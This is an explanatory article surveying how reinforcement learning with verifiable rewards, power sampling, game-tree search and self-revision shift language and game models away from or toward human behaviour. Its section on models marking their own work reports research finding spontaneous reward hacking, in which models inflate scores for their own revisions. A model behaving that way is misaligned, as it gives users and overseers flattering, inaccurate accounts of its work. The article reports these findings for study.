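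A model can be much better than another at solving problems in one attempt (pass@1) but worse when both get many attempts (pass@k with large k). Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while its trained version solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99% and the trained model still solves only 50%.

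In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their trained versions as k grows. According to Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Yue and colleagues also observed that the trained models' reasoning is concentrated in text to which the base model already gives high probability. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more frequent (sharpening) and does not discover new ones.

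Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They compared the 4-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by RLVR. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 19.8% of the problems and the base model 10.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%.

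Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve if it continues long enough. Duration might matter because each round of training samples from a model that earlier rounds have already changed, so the effects can compound like those of stepwise selection. If every round doubled the frequency of a one-in-a-million behaviour, that behaviour would be dominant after about 20 rounds. However, a reward for correct answers can't directly reinforce a solution that never appears among the samples. Training on easier problems may help by teaching the model steps that make the solution more likely.

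Pass@k can't fully settle the dispute, because it can both understate and overstate what a model can solve. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts will go unsolved in 97% of tests with 256 attempts. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts at each. Some of the base model's successes at large k may therefore be lucky guesses rather than rare but sound solutions.

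### Power sampling

If RLVR only sharpens what a base model already does, sampling the base model differently should give the same results. Karan and Du tried this with power sampling, which is designed to draw each complete response in proportion to p^α, where p is the response's probability under the base model and α is a number above 1. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method needs no checker or training.

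Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution with "Factor" 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with "Let" and continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of these responses has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each whole response. The "Factor" response then has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and the three "Let" responses have a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model begins with "Factor" 57% of the time. A temperature of 1/2 squares the probabilities of the first words instead, giving 0.16 and 0.36, so the model begins with "Factor" only 31% of the time.

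*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves a general relation between power sampling and low-temperature sampling. To get power sampling's probability for the next token, we multiply the token's low-temperature weight by the sum of p^α over every possible continuation, where p is the continuation's probability given that token, then rescale. In the example, this sum is 1 for "Factor" and 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3, for "Let". Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to a few very probable continuations, while a low temperature can favour an opening that leads to many less probable ones.

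Nobody can compute p^α for every possible response, so Karan and Du used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a target distribution through many small random changes. The software starts with a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the rewrites come straight from the base model, the software always accepts a more probable draft and accepts a less probable one with probability (p_new/p_old)^(α−1). With α = 4, a draft half as probable as the old one has a one-in-eight chance of being accepted. After enough repetitions, the drafts follow the target distribution. Karan and Du extended each response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block, which required about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

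On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after RLVR. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0%, which is most of the gain from power sampling, with less compute. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, while the RLVR model, which had been trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. Power sampling also beat RLVR at pass@k for every k above 1, and it matched the base model at large k, so it kept the base model's variety.

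Power sampling selects text that is more probable than usual under the base model, so it is unlikely to produce anything wildly unlike the training data. It mainly increases KL(human, model), because it loses the rarer things that people also write.

### Tests on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on AIME and the easier MATH-500. They used the same settings as Karan and Du, except for a longer limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in per cent. "Greedy" means always choosing the most likely token.

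| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 75.98 | 74.60 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15 | 46.80 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.00 | 16.67 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
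| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.83 | 23.33 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

Power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH-500. These gains are much smaller than Karan and Du's, partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME, where RLVR scored about 5 to 14 points higher. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so the individual figures are noisy, but RLVR led in all four comparisons.

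Power sampling also did not widen the range of problems that Qwen3-4B could solve on MATH-500. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. On AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A method that favours probable text risks repetition because loops are very probable once they have begun.

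The results of the two tests probably differ because power sampling helps when the model's most probable answer is right. This is often the case for a model that solves 71% of problems on a single attempt. When a model solves only 10%, its most probable answers are usually wrong, and sharpening makes it give them more often. RLVR can raise the probability of a correct answer even when the base model's most probable answer is wrong, because the reward comes from outside the model.

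The sampler may also be at fault. Karan and Du's sampler picks rewriting points at random, so if a model chooses its approach at token 50 of a 5,000-token response, only about 1% of rewrites go back far enough to reconsider it. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, instead choose points where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. They report beating earlier samplers and RLVR-trained models on four tests, including the 2026 AIME. Ji and colleagues, who estimate the future-continuation factor from short trial runs, report matching or beating RLVR in several settings on easier tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to direct rewrites to important positions, using a different rule, and still found no gain on AIME. Their result is evidence against power sampling as they ran it, but a better sampler might do more.

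Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question p^α as a target. They found that existing samplers don't get close to it with a realistic amount of computation. One method maintains a population of 64 partial responses, but its finished responses descended from only six distinct openings. A much simpler procedure, stepwise selection with the model's own probability as the score, did almost as well. It ran 16 samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, the simpler procedure solved 70.0% of MATH-500, against 70.6% for the population method and 63.1% for sampling at a low temperature.

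Talwar and colleagues trained models to match p^α directly, to find out what a faithful version would do. This training gave the best results of any method for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow requests. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than the population method on MATH-500. The plain base model collapsed into giving answers that were far too short.

The collapse follows from the target, p^α, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response is about 13,000 times as probable as a 100-token one, and with α = 4 this ratio grows to about 3 × 10^16. The existing samplers avoided the problem only because they were inaccurate. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers' benefit comes from selecting probable responses and doesn't depend on matching p^α. Ordinary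 best-of-n, scored by average log-probability per token, beat the population method on a set of graduate-level science questions for all three models.

### The decisions that reinforcement learning changed

Changes in the model's top choice at a few tokens, rather than sharpening, account for most of the gain on AIME. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on the same text as it was generated. They sampled from the base model when both models had the same top choice for the next token, and used the trained model's choice when they differed. The top choices differed at only about 4% of tokens, but using the trained model's choice there raised accuracy on the 120 problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%.

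In all 1,920 combined responses, the first change was to begin with "Alright", as the trained model's responses usually did. Making the base model begin with this word, with no further help, produced about a third of the full gain, raising its accuracy to 13.2%. The word probably makes the model continue like somebody working carefully through a problem, instead of calculating immediately.

The later changes added another 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and many of these were paraphrases. A few turned a conclusion into a check. In one response, after the solution reached a total of 809, the trained model supplied "Wait", and the base model then considered whether it had counted anything twice. Because the base model continues from each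 new word, small changes had large effects, and the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

The timing of these changes matters. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Starting with "Alright" and then using the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement gave an accuracy of only 14.7%. The trained model had learned which word to use at a particular point, which neither simple rules nor the base model's own preferences could reproduce.

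These words all appear in human writing, and the base model could already check its work. In this experiment, RLVR seems to have made existing behaviours more frequent and better timed. It also made the model's responses less varied. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model 3.2. The combined system kept more of that variety and solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, about six percentage points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. So the trained model's choices can help with problems that it doesn't solve by itself.

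Making existing behaviour more frequent can still change a model a great deal. At the theoretical optimum of RLVR with a reward of 1 for correct answers and a KL penalty of strength β, each correct response becomes e^(1/β) times as probable relative to the wrong ones. With β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a success rate of one in 10,000 to 69%. DeepSeek's β of 0.001 would set practically no limit on the increase. Actual training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows that reinforcement learning can make a behaviour routine even if a user of the base model would probably never have seen it. The same applies to any undesirable behaviour that earns the reward. A single round of best-of-n would need about 12,000 samples per question to raise a one-in-10,000 behaviour to the same frequency, while the trained model needs only one.

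## What did search do to models of human play in games?

Board games allow a more direct test of imitation than mathematics problems do. Game servers hold millions of recorded human moves, so researchers can train a network to predict them, run it with and without search, and count how often each version picks the move the person played. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2022 and used networks built for a single game. The results are no longer notable as feats of play, but they are still some of the cleanest measurements of how search affects a model trained to imitate people.

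### Monte Carlo tree search

The usual method in Go is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game one at a time. It needs a prior, meaning a probability for each legal move, and some way to estimate who is winning. The prior usually comes from a network that predicts moves. For each move, the software stores its prior P, the number of times it has tried the move, n, and the average result of those tries, Q. Each pass through the tree, or playout, has four steps:

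1. Selection. From the current position, the software repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n), where N is the total number of tries of all moves in that position and c is a constant.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and gets priors for the next moves from the network.
3. Evaluation. It estimates the result from there, either with a second network or by playing a quick game to the end.
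4. Backup. It adds this result to the average of every move on the path.

After the last playout, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The term with c in it favours moves that have a high prior and few tries. It shrinks for a move each time the software tries that move, so the results gradually count for more than the prior. Suppose a network trained on human games gives one move a probability of 99.99% and the only alternative 0.01%, and the software assumes that an untried move is about as good as the tried one. The software will first try the rare move after about 10,000 playouts. If that move is clearly better, nearly all the following playouts go to it, and after about 20,000 playouts in total it has the most tries. A search with 50 playouts would never try it. A small search therefore mostly chooses among moves that people often play, while a large one can choose a move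 that people hardly ever play.

### Search and self-play in AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined this kind of search with imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an online server. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, they used another 30 million positions, from games between copies of this stronger network, to train a value network to predict the winner.

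The search still took its priors from the human-trained network because AlphaGo played better that way. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo could therefore depart from human play because of the search, the self-play or both. A tournament between partial versions of the program, with five seconds per move, helps separate their effects. Its ratings are in Elo points, where a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning.

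| Version | Self-play value network? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained network, no search | No | 1517 |
| Search, evaluating by quick games | No | 2416 |
| Search, evaluating by value network | Yes | 2177 |
| Search, evaluating by both | Yes | 2890 |

A small, fast network, also trained on human moves, played the quick games, so search with only human-trained networks added 899 points. The self-play value network added another 474. By comparison, without any search, the self-play copy won 80% of games against the original, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. More search also helped with the same networks. At two seconds per move, going from one search thread to 40 raised the full program's rating from 2203 to 2890.

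Even the 899 points came partly from the rules of Go rather than purely from imitation. The rules determined the winner of every quick game, which gave the search an outside score, much like the answer checker in RLVR. Human-trained networks with search were still about 500 points below Fan Hui, the European champion. A larger version of the full program beat him 5–0 in October 2015.

### Move 37

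In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Google said there was a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it, a figure that comes from AlphaGo's own model of human play. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still presents the move as a sign that AI was ready for scientific problems.

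Tree search can reach such moves much more easily than best-of-n. Best-of-n can make a move at most n times as likely, but tree search doesn't have this limit because each good result makes the software try the move again.

But its rarity alone doesn't put move 37 outside human behaviour, because people also play moves this improbable. Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, the only one he won. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less could together make up as much as 2.5% of human play.

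The tournament results don't show which part of AlphaGo was responsible for Move 37. The value network, which had learned from self-play, probably mattered, since something had to rate the resulting position highly. Chance also played a part. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might not have made the move, because the training involved several sources of randomness.

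### Search that makes a model more human

AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and did not measure how human its play was. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured both playing strength and similarity to human play. For chess they used Maia, a set of networks released by McIlroy-Young and colleagues in 2020. Each network imitates players within a narrow range of ratings on the server Lichess; Maia1900, for example, imitates those rated 1900 to 1999. For Go they trained a network on professional games played between 1900 and 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016.

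Each network got 50 playouts per move. The priors and the estimates of who was winning came from human games, with no self-play, so any change in behaviour came from the search. The human prior served as an anchor policy, a model of human behaviour that the search is penalised for departing from. The constant c sets the strength of this penalty, from near zero, where the search ignores the prior, to very large, where it reproduces the prior.

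In the table, accuracy is the percentage of human moves that the model predicted correctly. Loss is the log loss on those moves, the same measure used in training on text, and lower is better. "Wins" is the model's percentage score against the same network without search. The chess columns are for Maia1900.

| c | Chess accuracy | Chess loss | Chess wins | Go accuracy | Go loss | Go wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
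| No search | 53.2 | 1.440 | – | 57.8 | 1.388 | – |
| 10 | 53.6 | 1.429 | 72.2 | 58.1 | 1.362 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 1.422 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 1.359 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 1.418 | 88.0 | 58.5 | 1.362 | 87.6 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 1.443 | 92.2 | 58.1 | 1.391 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 1.529 | 94.4 | 57.1 | 1.478 | 96.4 |

Search made the models much stronger and also better at predicting people when it was moderately anchored to human play. Weakening that anchor made them stronger still but less human-like.

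The loss columns measure this more fully than accuracy does, because they cover the whole range of moves that people might choose. As with text, a change in loss equals the change in KL(human, model). Compared with no search, search at c = 2 brought the chess model 0.022 nats per move closer to people, while search at c = 0.5 took it 0.089 nats per move further away.

At c = 1, the models won over 90% of their games and still beat the original networks on accuracy, but their loss was no better than before. They were better at picking the most likely human move, but not at predicting the full distribution of human moves.

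These gains in accuracy are only about one percentage point, but the standard errors are 0.1 or less. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had earlier found that search with the settings of an ordinary chess engine made Maia considerably worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues attributed their different result to their choice of parameters.

### Why search helped

Strong players look ahead before they move. A network that answers immediately has to predict the result of that calculation, and it is often wrong. Adding search lets the model do some of the calculation. Jacob and colleagues note that Maia1900, which answers immediately, plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games, where those people also have little time to calculate.

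If this explanation is right, search should help most in predicting people who calculate a lot, and it does. At the best setting for each model, search raised accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. Stronger players also seem to need a looser anchor, since the best c was 5 for the two weaker groups and 2 for the strongest. Search also helped more when players had more time to think. Among the 1900-rated players, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games and 1.7 points in ten-minute games.

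In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a model called Allie to predict people's moves and how long they would think about them. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength was within 49 Elo points of its opponents' on average, a closer match than with no search or a fixed amount.

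Language models may be in a similar position to Maia when they predict text that its writer thought about first, so some extra inference compute could improve their imitation too. But the chess results depended on a human anchor. Jacob and colleagues also tested KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play. Versions ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level predicted professional moves only 35% to 43% of the time.

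### How more search loosens the anchor

The formula in the selection step looks like a rule of thumb, and AlphaGo's designers did choose it by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. If y is the share of playouts that each move receives, the search approximately maximises

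Σ Q(a) × y(a) − λ × KL(prior, y), with λ = c × √N / (A + N),

where N is the number of playouts so far and A is the number of legal moves. The first part rewards good results, and the second penalises departures from the prior.

Once N is well above A, λ is roughly c/√N, so a hundred times as many playouts make the penalty ten times weaker. If the prior is a model of human play, more inference compute therefore holds the search less closely to human play, even if no other setting changes.

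In the chess experiment, Jacob and colleagues found that leaving A out of the formula gave a better match at 50 playouts. Without A, λ is about 0.28 at c = 2 and 0.07 at c = 0.5. Keeping c at 2 and running 800 playouts also gives 0.07, so a setting that made Maia1900 more human at 50 playouts might well make it less human at 800. This prediction is rough because more playouts also improve the estimates of Q, and the main experiments did not go beyond 50. Developers could keep the anchor equally strong by raising c in proportion to √N.

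The order of the KL divergence also matters. Here the prior comes first, as in KL(human, model), so the penalty for adopting moves that people rarely play is light. Suppose people choose a certain move once in 10,000 times, and its value is 0.2 higher than the usual move's, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). If these values are known, the formula gives the rare move half of the playouts once λ falls to 0.1. With the order reversed, λ would have to fall to about 0.022.

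### Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues used that other order for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Everyone writes their moves in secret and reveals them at the same time, so ordinary tree search doesn't work. Players also need one another's help to win. In no-press Diplomacy, the version the researchers studied, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

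The piKL method has each player maximise expected reward − λ × KL(policy, anchor), where the policy is the player's set of probabilities over possible orders. On each turn, the software draws up to 30 likely sets of orders per player from a network trained on human games. It then simulates the players' choices for 512 rounds. Each round shifts every player's policy towards orders that would have done well against the other players' orders, and back towards the anchor. The software then averages the policies from all the rounds.

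In piKL, λ stays fixed, so more rounds of search do not weaken the penalty for departing from the anchor policy. Jacob and colleagues prove an upper bound on the KL divergence between the final policy and the anchor. As the number of rounds grows, this bound approaches D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. With rewards of at most 1 and λ = 0.1, the bound approaches 10 nats per turn. With λ = 0.001, it approaches 1,000 nats, which is practically no restriction.

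Each agent played against six copies of the human-trained network. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders as well as the network did and scored 1.4 times as much. Search with no anchor scored well but predicted people badly, even though, like piKL, it could pick only from orders the human-trained network suggested. Consistently choosing the most rewarding of several human-like options was enough to make the play less human.

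With even a weak anchor (λ = 0.001), piKL scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted people about 6% better. In a group of eight different programs, it had the highest average score, at 32.9%, just ahead of an unanchored search at 31.3%. The human-trained network without search scored 7.9%.

Reinforcement learning reduced human-likeness far more than search did. DORA, an agent trained entirely through self-play, predicted only 29.1% of people's orders. A related agent predicted only 37.8%, even though it started from a network trained on human play.

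*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) explains why staying close to human play matters more in Diplomacy than in chess or Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone, and self-play can find it without human data. In a game that requires cooperation, there may be countless workable conventions, and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it did very well with copies of itself but badly with human-like partners.

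The agent Diplodocus kept the anchor during reinforcement learning as well as during search. It assumed that other players stay close to human habits, with a range of λ values, but used a low λ for its own moves. This allowed it to predict people well without having to play exactly like them.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. Diplodocus's choices were therefore partly outside human behaviour, but they stayed close enough to human conventions for people to work with it.

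### Human players changed too

Go players began to change how they played soon after AlphaGo appeared, so human play is not the fixed standard that all these comparisons assume. In one practice game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo had predicted a different reply from the one he made, and he said afterwards that he preferred AlphaGo's. By October 2017, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments, including an early invasion at the three-three point, near the corner of the board. Experts might have thought some of these openings poor two years before. The players didn't fully understand why the openings worked, and were not yet clearly winning more often with them.

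*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became more likely to be good.

But people have not caught up with the programs. In *go lives*, Lantz describes a match in which Shin Jinseo, the top human player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two.

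Whether a move counts as improbable for a human therefore depends on when the human games in the training data were played. Jacob and colleagues used a Go network trained only on games up to 2014, so it would probably underestimate how often today's professionals play AlphaGo's openings. A network trained on recent games would model the same moves as ordinary human play, even though people learned them from a machine.

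## What happens when a model repeatedly reads and revises its own output?

AlphaGo's search could use the rules of Go to determine who had won, but there are no such rules for determining whether an essay is good, so developers often have a model evaluate its own work. The model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it using the critique. The software repeats the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the critique contains no suggested changes.

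Repeated revision may make the text converge on something better, because it is often easier to find a fault in a finished draft than to avoid it while writing. But the model may also misjudge its drafts in the same direction every time, so that each round adds a little more of whatever it is biased towards. Which of these happens often depends on whether there is an outside check, such as a set of tests, a proof checker or a knowledgeable person.

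### Repairing and spoiling answers

Suppose a model gets a share A of its answers right at first. Revision repairs a share R of the wrong answers and spoils a share H of the right ones. As Tianzhu Zhang (2026) notes in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, accuracy then changes by

(1 − A) × R − A × H.

This is positive only if A is below R/(R + H). If R and H stay constant in later rounds, accuracy moves towards R/(R + H) from any starting point.

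Revision can lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right, because the model has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. Two Llama models in Zhang's study each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 43% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, although it spoiled 19% of its right answers. The 70-billion-parameter model spoiled only 5% of its right answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but its accuracy fell by about a point from 89%, which was above its R/(R + H) of about 87%.

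With a reliable outside check, the software can keep every answer that passes. H is then zero, and revision can't lower accuracy.

The first results were encouraging. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and revise their own output for up to four rounds on seven tasks. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, with most of the gain in the early rounds. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 in successive rounds. But GPT-4 gained only 0.2 points on mathematics, and ChatGPT's critique of its own mathematics was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Gains on mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

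Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that revision could substantially reduce accuracy. After two rounds without outside feedback, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on a multiple-choice common-sense test. When the software used the correct answers to decide when to stop, the same models rose to 97.5% and 89.7%. GPT-3.5's gain overstates the benefit of revision, because a model that learns its choice was wrong has one fewer option to choose from.

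Huang and colleagues also challenged one of the Self-Refine gains. In the task with the given concepts, the revision prompt had explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt. When they improved the original prompt, GPT-3.5's first attempt scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

Recent models revise more successfully, but mainly on tasks where they can check their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. One task, SAT, was to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values. Another task was to answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert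 knowledge. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | HLE, first answer | HLE, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

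When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its SAT answers, it corrected about three quarters of the wrong ones and kept all the right ones. On HLE, it changed about three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its overall HLE score still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose, but the revisions look more like new guesses than corrections. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

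Zhang's results for 29 open models are also mixed. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. On BoolQ, prompts that pressed the models harder to change their answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three rounds of revision on two Qwen3 models. The first round produced most of the gain, and the larger model did slightly worse in the third.

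### When the model marks its own work

When a model revises work such as a translation or an essay, it often relies on its own score for the draft instead of a right answer. In the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured self-bias, the model's score minus the true score, over ten rounds of revision. They tested six models on translation, writing with required words, and mathematics.

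For translation, the scale ran from −25 to a perfect 0. A human rater scored 50 of each model's translations from Yoruba before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, which GPT-4 translated as four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but didn't correct the errors about the mice. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

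Even an impartial judge would produce some of this inflation. The software accepted a new version only if the model scored it higher, so it tended to keep versions the model had overrated, much as best-of-n does. But Xu and colleagues also found signs that the models preferred their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini initially scored another system's translations too harshly. After paraphrasing those translations, they scored the paraphrases more generously, although the quality had gone down.

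Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found inflated scores without this kind of selection, since every new draft replaced the old one. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model revised each essay five times, and another copy acted as the judge. Three human annotators then marked each version out of 10 without seeing any other version of the same essay.

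With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of GPT-3.5, shown one essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came largely from the conversation, not simply from using a model as the judge. It was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when the judge and the author were shown different numbers of earlier drafts.

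People might show the same bias. A tutor who has suggested changes to five drafts might overrate the last one, but Pan and colleagues had no human judges in that position. The effect was also somewhat weaker in better models. GPT-4's scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's, and human scores for its later drafts rose. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 levelled off after the fifth round, while the smaller versions' bias kept growing. Feedback from a program with access to a correct translation reduced the bias and improved the translations.

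### Conversations between copies

A model can also read its own output by talking to another copy of itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space to represent silence.

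The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 such conversations, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that the conversations tended to reach from different starting points, and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, which gave it a specific task or role.

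Later Claude models settle on different topics when copies of the same model talk to each other. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the most common topic was "performativity" for Opus 4.6, in about 46% of conversations, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5, in about 50%. Another page of the summary reports that Mythos Preview's main topic was uncertainty, in 50% of conversations. In 55% of its conversations, the copies ended up in coherent but circular discussions of why they couldn't conclude.

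Models from other companies settle into different patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that copies of GPT-5.2 in conversation tended to build things together. One pair kept refining a "Growth Contract" template, although neither had any personal details to put in it. One reader measured the repetition in the post's transcripts by compressing them, since repetitive text shrinks more. Transcripts from GPT-5.2 and the Claude models shrank by a factor of about 10 to 12, and those from various versions of Olmo by 15 to 57.

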